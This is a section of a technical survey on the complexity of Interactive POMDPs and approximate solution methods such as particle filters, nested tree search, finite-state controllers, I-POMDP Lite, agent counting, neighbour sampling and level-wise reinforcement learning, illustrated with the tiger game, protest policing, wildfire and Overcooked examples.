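I-POMDPs are at least as hard to solve as POMDPs, since a level-0 I-POMDP is a POMDP. The claim that they are usually no harder depends on what the analysis holds fixed.

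Seuken and Zilberstein object that this analysis holds the nesting level l fixed. If l is part of the input, a few digits can specify a level at which M^l is enormous. They estimate that the problem is then at least EXP-hard and probably hard for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. EXPSPACE contains NEXP. They call this a preliminary evaluation because they don't give the formal reduction that a proof would need.

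Two points weaken this objection. First, the number l takes few digits to write, but the agent's prior also has to specify the models at every level, so the description is at least as long as l unless some rule generates them. Second, M^l measures time, and PSPACE limits only memory. A computer can solve the models one after another in the same memory, so having many of them doesn't by itself take the problem out of PSPACE.

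The number of models is a more serious difficulty. The analysis takes M as given, and a memory bound that is polynomial in the length of the input allows more memory when the input lists more models. To cover everything j might do in three steps of the tiger game, with j hearing only growls, i needs 2,187 models, one for each of j's policies. For four steps it needs 14 million. A Dec-POMDP planner would have to search through these same policies for j. The I-POMDP puts them in the prior instead, where they count as part of the input. A short list of models keeps the problem small, but i's plan may then be poor if j follows a policy that isn't on the list.

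Above level 1, even writing down the prior is a problem. In the tiger game, j's level-0 belief is one number, and i's level-1 belief about it is a pair of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, one for each position of the tiger. A level-2 belief is a distribution over such curves, and a curve can need any number of parameters. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* shows that beliefs nested this deeply can't, in general, assign a probability to every lower-level belief. The planner has to restrict which beliefs the agents can have before the problem is defined well enough to classify.

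Adding agents also complicates Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's justification for "usually PSPACE-complete", which is that an I-POMDP is likely to have more states than steps. For a POMDP, that condition keeps the horizon in proportion to the length of the problem's description. With twenty protestors and 2.7 × 10²¹ interactive states, the same condition would allow a horizon of a billion billion steps, even though the prior could list just 200 models. The limit on the horizon would have to be the number of physical states instead.

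The complexity class may matter little to anyone writing a solver. Seuken and Zilberstein note that algorithms for both frameworks took doubly exponential time in practice. Twenty years later, Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games*, still say that higher-order reasoning in I-POMDPs is intractable because the belief space grows exponentially with nesting depth. They avoid nesting by having every player track the same joint distribution over states and everyone's observation histories, much like the occupancy state of a Dec-POMDP. This requires all players to know the whole game, including one another's rewards, and to settle on the same equilibrium, but an I-POMDP agent doesn't need to assume either.

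## Approximate methods for I-POMDPs

Approximate methods for I-POMDPs shrink different parts of the planning problem. Some represent the agent's belief with a sample, some consider fewer models of each other agent, and some count the other agents instead of tracking them individually. Most published tests have only two agents, but counting has let one agent plan among more than 1,000 others.

### Sampling beliefs

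*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* introduces the interactive particle filter, which represents agent i's belief by n samples, or particles. Each particle is one possible interactive state, so it contains a physical state and a model of the other agent, j. If i is at level 2 or higher, j's belief inside each particle is itself a set of n particles. After i acts and receives an observation, the filter takes each particle through these steps:

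1. Solve j's model and pick one of its predicted actions at random.
2. Pick the next physical state at random, using the transition probabilities for the two agents' actions.
3. Make a copy of the particle for each observation j might receive, and update j's belief in that copy. At level 1 this is an ordinary POMDP update. At higher levels the filter runs again on j's own particles.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of j's observation times the probability of i's observation.

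Finally, the filter draws n new particles at random from all the weighted copies, which tends to remove the unlikely ones.

The paper illustrates this with two particles in the tiger game. The tiger is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and j's belief is 0.5 in both, so j listens. Each particle splits in two, because j could hear a growl on either side. Suppose i hears a growl on the left and no creak. This has probability 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left, so the copy in which the tiger is on the left and j heard it there gets a weight of 0.85 × 0.765, or about 0.65. After rescaling to sum to 1, the four weights are 0.7225, 0.1275, 0.0225 and 0.1275, the same as in the exact update.

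In this example, the error comes entirely from the final draw. If the filter keeps two particles, there is a 72% chance that the tiger is on the left in both, and i would then be certain of something it should believe with probability 0.85. With 1,000 particles, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.01.

Nesting makes the filter much slower. In the tiger game, one belief update with 1,000 particles took a third of a second at level 1 and almost 12 minutes at level 2. Covering the possible beliefs with a regular grid was slower still, taking 85 seconds at level 1 and 77 minutes at level 2.

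With more agents, each particle holds one model for each of the others, so the filter never has to list all the combinations of models. For a fixed level and a fixed number of particles, the number of models it solves grows only polynomially with the number of agents. But each added agent enlarges the interactive state space, which then takes more particles to cover with the same accuracy. The paper tested only two agents, so it is unclear how quickly the number of particles would have to rise.

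The paper also bounds how much reward the approximation can lose at level 1. For two steps of the tiger game with 1,000 particles, the bound was 41.5, while the largest loss in the tests was zero. Finding a useful bound for higher levels is difficult because a small error in j's belief can change its predicted action. With one step left, j opens a door if it is 91% sure where the tiger is, but listens if it is 89% sure.

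The particle filter doesn't reduce the number of futures agent i has to plan for. In the tiger game, i has three actions and six possible observations, which gives 18 branches per step and over 100,000 possible beliefs by the fifth step. The paper adds a second kind of sampling, in which the planner considers only observations drawn at random according to their probabilities. The planner could then plan seven steps in 12 minutes, whereas without this sampling it ran out of memory after four. The gain was much smaller at short horizons in a drone surveillance problem with only three possible observations, since a few draws usually include most of them.

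### Nested tree search

A planner can save more work by solving j's problem only where the answer matters to i. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) summarises one such method, Interactive Nested Tree Monte-Carlo Planning (I-NTMCP), which Schwartz and two colleagues published in 2022. Like the single-agent planner POMCP, I-NTMCP starts from the agent's current belief and grows a search tree by simulation.

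I-NTMCP keeps one tree for each nesting level, which encodes an approximate policy for an agent at that level. It concentrates on the parts of agent j's policy relevant to agent i's current belief, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every belief j might have. It planned effectively in a problem with over 88,000 states and could use much deeper nesting than earlier methods. However, it has to assume that j reasons at one particular level.

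### Keeping fewer models

Merging models of j that predict the same behaviour loses nothing, but i generally has to solve the models to find out which ones do. In *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi, Zeng and Chen use a test that takes less computation, based on the idea that models with similar beliefs probably lead to the same behaviour. They group j's models with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and keep a fixed number of representatives at each step.

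For example, with one step left in the tiger game, j opens the right-hand door whether its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.95 or 0.97, so one model can stand for both. The test is less reliable near the 0.9 threshold for opening a door.

Fixing the number of representatives stops the models from multiplying over time. With ten models of j and two possible growls, i builds at most 20 models at each step and cuts them back to ten. Without this limit, i could have up to 10,240 models after ten steps. The particle filter also keeps a fixed number of samples, but many of them may predict the same behaviour. Doshi and colleagues therefore expect clustering to give similar or better plans with the same number of models. They bound the resulting error in j's predicted policy, but only for two agents.

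### Nested controllers

*Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs* (Sonu and Doshi, 2012) replaces the list of models with a finite-state controller for j. For any belief j holds, some node of the controller provides an action. An interactive state is then a physical state together with a node. With three nodes, the tiger game has six interactive states instead of infinitely many.

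The algorithm begins with a one-node controller at each level and expands it once, so that it has at most one node per action. It then repeats these steps, starting from level 0:

1. Calculate the value of each node in each interactive state by solving a set of linear equations.
2. Look for a random mixture of actions and next nodes that would be better than an existing node in every interactive state. A linear programme can do this. If it finds one, replace the node.
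3. Move up a level. The controller below may have just changed, so the values at this level have to be recalculated before the planner tries to improve it.

When the algorithm cannot improve any node, it may add one to allow further improvement. The table compares its results on the two-agent tiger game with those of interactive point-based value iteration, the best earlier method. That method plans at a chosen set of beliefs but has to include every model that j could reach.

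| Nesting level | Time with controllers | Average reward with controllers | Average reward with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 s | 11.34 | 5.34 |
| 2 | 1,109 s | 12.48 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3,533 s | 13.00 | no result |
| 4 | 3,232 s | 13.22 | no result |

Each extra level added less reward than the one before, although the third and fourth levels took about an hour each. The method also solved a money-laundering problem with 99 physical states at level 1 in 23 minutes, with a 12-node controller. Its main weakness is that it can stop at a poor controller, because it accepts a new node only if the node is better in every interactive state.

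Even with controllers, the number of interactive states grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three nodes per agent, a tiger game would have 162 interactive states for five agents and about 7 billion for 21. Sonu and Doshi's 2012 tests had two agents. A 2014 version of their method handled five agents in an extended tiger game, which Sonu and colleagues describe as the previous best result for scaling up the number of agents.

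Schwartz describes a second tree-search method, which does without nesting. The agent has a fixed list of policies the others might follow and learns which ones fit their behaviour. The method assumes that the list includes the policies the others actually use. The largest test had four agents and about 10¹⁴ states.

### Assuming that the others see everything

In *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, Hoang and Low (2013) present I-POMDP Lite, which makes the stronger simplifying assumption that j can see the full state and thinks i can see it too. The planner can then predict j's behaviour by solving a series of MDPs. At the lowest level, an agent assumes that the other acts at random, and at each higher level it assumes that the other uses some mixture of the lower levels.

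This removes j's beliefs from the problem. The physical state alone determines the probability of each of j's actions, so i needs a belief only about the physical state. With B sampled beliefs, l levels and h steps, the planning time for two agents is on the order of

$$h\,|S|\,\big(l\,|S| + B^2\big)$$

if the numbers of actions and observations are fixed. It therefore grows only linearly with the horizon and the nesting level.

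Hoang and Low compared I-POMDP Lite with the older interactive point-based value iteration (I-PBVI) in a competitive game with ten states. I-PBVI had 66,110 interactive states when planning two steps and ran out of memory at three, while I-POMDP Lite planned ten steps in 24 seconds. Against an opponent that could see the full state, I-POMDP Lite scored 24.7 and I-PBVI scored −37.9. Against an opponent with limited sight, the kind I-PBVI was designed for, I-POMDP Lite scored 17.4 and I-PBVI 13.3. Planning further ahead doesn't fully explain the advantage, because I-POMDP Lite scored 15.2 when it planned only one step.

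Hoang and Low also bound the reward that i can lose by predicting j incorrectly. If ε is the largest error in the predicted probability of any action in any state, γ is the discount factor and R_max is the highest reward, the loss is at most

$$2\,\varepsilon\,|A|\,R_{\max}\left[\gamma^{h-1} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{3\gamma|O|}{1-\gamma}\right)\right]$$

The bound is proportional to the prediction error ε, but it is very loose. In the ten-state game, with three actions, eight observations and a discount factor of 0.95, it is about 54,800 εR_max. If rewards range from −R_max to R_max, the values of any two policies differ by at most 40R_max, so the bound is informative only if every predicted probability is within about 0.0007 of the truth.

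Assuming that the other agent sees the state is most reasonable when sensors are accurate and actions rarely fail, because an agent that is almost certain of the state has little reason to act differently from one that sees it. The assumption can mislead in the tiger game, where a j that could see the tiger would open the prize door at every step, but a j that starts with no idea where the tiger is will listen first.

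Under I-POMDP Lite, i would therefore expect the tiger to move at every step. Each growl would raise i's belief that the tiger is behind the door it heard the growl from to 0.85, and the next expected move would return that belief to 0.5. The belief would never reach the 0.9 needed to open a door, so i would listen at all three steps, for a total reward of −3. If i correctly predicted that j would listen for the first two steps, it could plan to open a door after two matching growls, for an expected total reward of 2.72. Planning for more steps wouldn't help, because i would still listen at every step.

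I-POMDP Lite assumes that j sees everything. Such an agent never needs to gather information, so I-POMDP Lite can't predict when j will do so. Nested tree search avoids this assumption. According to Schwartz, one such method, I-NTMCP, found substantially better policies than I-POMDP Lite and was in some cases more than 50 times as fast.

### Counting the other agents

The many-agent I-POMDP of Sonu and colleagues is designed for problems like policing a protest, where it matters how many protestors take an action but not which ones. It stores a separate distribution over each protestor's possible models, treating different protestors' models as independent, and replaces joint actions with counts of how many protestors take each action.

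Peaceful and disruptive protestors affect a protest differently, so the planner counts them separately. In I-POMDP terms, they have different frames, and each count is the number of agents with a given frame that take a given action.

The planner also uses context-specific independence, which lets it leave out counts that make no difference in a particular situation. The protest's intensity at one site depends on how many protestors choose that site, but not on how the rest move between the other two. If both police units are at the site, the protest calms down whatever the protestors do, so the planner needn't count anyone. It treats all irrelevant actions as a single dummy action.

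The table shows how much this helps with 500 peaceful and 500 disruptive protestors who have four actions each.

| What the planner keeps track of | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Each protestor's action | about 10⁶⁰² |
| How many of each type take each action | 4.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| How many of each type protest at one particular site | 251,001 |

To find the probability of each count, the planner adds one protestor at a time. Suppose the first goes to a site with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, each averaged over that protestor's possible models. After the first protestor, the count is zero with probability 0.8 and one with probability 0.2. After the second, it is zero with probability 0.32, one with probability 0.56 and two with probability 0.12. If k combinations of frame and action matter in a given situation, the number of possible counts grows roughly as N^k, so the method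 depends on k being small.

Each protestor's next action depends on what that protestor has observed, so the police still have to update their beliefs about each protestor's models. They therefore can't just add the counts to the physical state and solve the result as a POMDP.

With five protestors and two steps, the new solver and an ordinary one both found a policy worth 76.88, but the new one took 0.60 seconds and the ordinary one took 603. With three steps, the times were 18 and 2,480 seconds. Going from two protestors to five added only 0.05 seconds to the new solver's two-step time. The equal values suggest that counting loses nothing. They are weaker evidence for treating the protestors' models as independent, because the ordinary solver probably made the same assumption.

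Counting doesn't slow the growth in the number of possible beliefs as the horizon lengthens. The police's own actions and observations give 72 branches per step and 373,248 possible beliefs by the fourth step. Sonu and colleagues could plan exactly with a few hundred protestors. For larger groups they sampled the police's observations, and if an observation was missing from the sample, the police took the action with the best immediate reward. With more than 1,000 protestors, planning took 4.5 hours for three steps and about seven hours for four. Sonu and colleagues don't report how much reward the police lost through sampling at that size.

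### Modelling a sample of the neighbours

The many-agent I-POMDP still has to keep track of every other agent's models. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by using an idea from opinion polling. The planning agent models only a sample of its neighbours, which are the agents that can affect its problem, and assumes that the other neighbours behave similarly.

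Eck and colleagues use the example of a team of firefighters who can't communicate. A firefighter who runs out of suppressant has to leave for a while to recharge, so each one has to predict which of the others are present as well as what they will do. If the physical state included whether each of 40 neighbours was present, the number of possible states would be multiplied by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Eck and colleagues instead include this information in the model of each neighbour.

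The agent predicts its neighbours' actions with the same nested MDPs as I-POMDP Lite. If half of the neighbours it models would fight a fire, it assumes that each of its neighbours will do so with probability 0.5. It has to model 34 out of 50 neighbours to estimate such a proportion to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and 18 to estimate it to within 0.2.

Sampling saves more computation when there are more neighbours. For an error of 0.1, the same formula gives a sample of 90 from 1,000 neighbours, and at most 99 from a group of any size. If there are several types of agent, such as ground firefighters and helicopters, each type needs its own sample.

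An error that is acceptable in an opinion poll can be large for a planner. With 50 neighbours, an error of 0.1 corresponds to five firefighters, and putting out a fire may require a minimum number. In the tests, small fires needed at least 10 firefighters, large ones 20 and huge ones 30. An agent could therefore expect enough help to put out a fire when too few others were coming.

Eck and colleagues give an upper bound on the reward an agent can lose in this way, but the bound multiplies the error in each configuration's probability by the number of configurations. Even their smallest test had 15,256 configurations, so an error of one in 10,000 would make the bound larger than any possible loss.

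The agent chooses its actions with a version of POMCP that samples a configuration of the other agents' actions before each simulated step. The tests covered five wildfire problems with 40 to 50 agents, and the largest had about 10³⁰ joint actions. Each agent had 5 seconds to plan, or 20 in one problem. The new method earned significantly more reward than two simpler methods in four problems, and about the same as the better of them in the fifth. An older I-POMDP Lite solver failed to produce a usable policy for only ten agents after almost a week.

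Modelling fewer neighbours raised the reward in all but the simplest problem. It left time for more simulations, which mattered more than accurate predictions. In one problem, part of the gain came from sampling error. Two shared fires were equally good targets, and the errors happened to make agents favour one of them, which helped them coordinate. These results show that the method is practical when planning time is limited, but not how close the agents came to the best possible teamwork.

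### Learning to reason in levels

Another approach is to do most of the nested reasoning in advance by training policies level by level, each against those below it. Cui and colleagues (2021) used a similar idea to train agents to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with unfamiliar partners. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) use this approach to train an AI agent to work with people, who adapt to the agent while it adapts to them.

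Their test is a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players have to settle on one of three recipes without talking, and each contributes an ingredient. The training has three stages:

1. Design a set of fixed level-0 policies by hand. They don't respond to the partner's strategy.
2. Train several level-1 policies, each against some of the level-0 policies. To do well, a level-1 policy has to work out which partner it has and adapt to it.
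3. Freeze the level-1 policies and train the level-2 agent against them, without telling it which one it is playing with. It learns how a partner that is itself adapting will respond to its actions.

A recurrent neural network summarises what has happened so far, and the level-2 agent chooses an action from this summary and its current observation, without calculating a belief over interactive states. Adding a level would require another round of training, but the agent wouldn't have to solve its partner's planning problem during the game.

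Training the levels in order also discourages private signals. Two agents that learn together might use an arbitrary movement to mean a particular recipe, which would confuse anyone else. If the level-0 policies contain no such signals, a level-1 policy gains nothing by learning one, because its partners wouldn't understand it. Biswas and colleagues prove that in this case no level develops such signals, provided that each level learns an optimal policy for playing with frozen partners and that a single policy could coordinate with all those partners.

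The trained agents did better than existing methods with unfamiliar adaptive partners and with 25 human participants in a study. The participants also found the agents more responsive. However, the method covers only two players and two levels of nesting, and it assumes that people adapt by reasoning about their partner in this way.

It is unclear how well the approach would work in larger teams. With ten possible level-1 policies and four teammates, the level-2 agent could face 10,000 combinations of teammates, or 715 if the teammates were interchangeable. Training could sample from these combinations instead of covering them all, but the agent would still have to work out from its teammates' behaviour which policies they were following.
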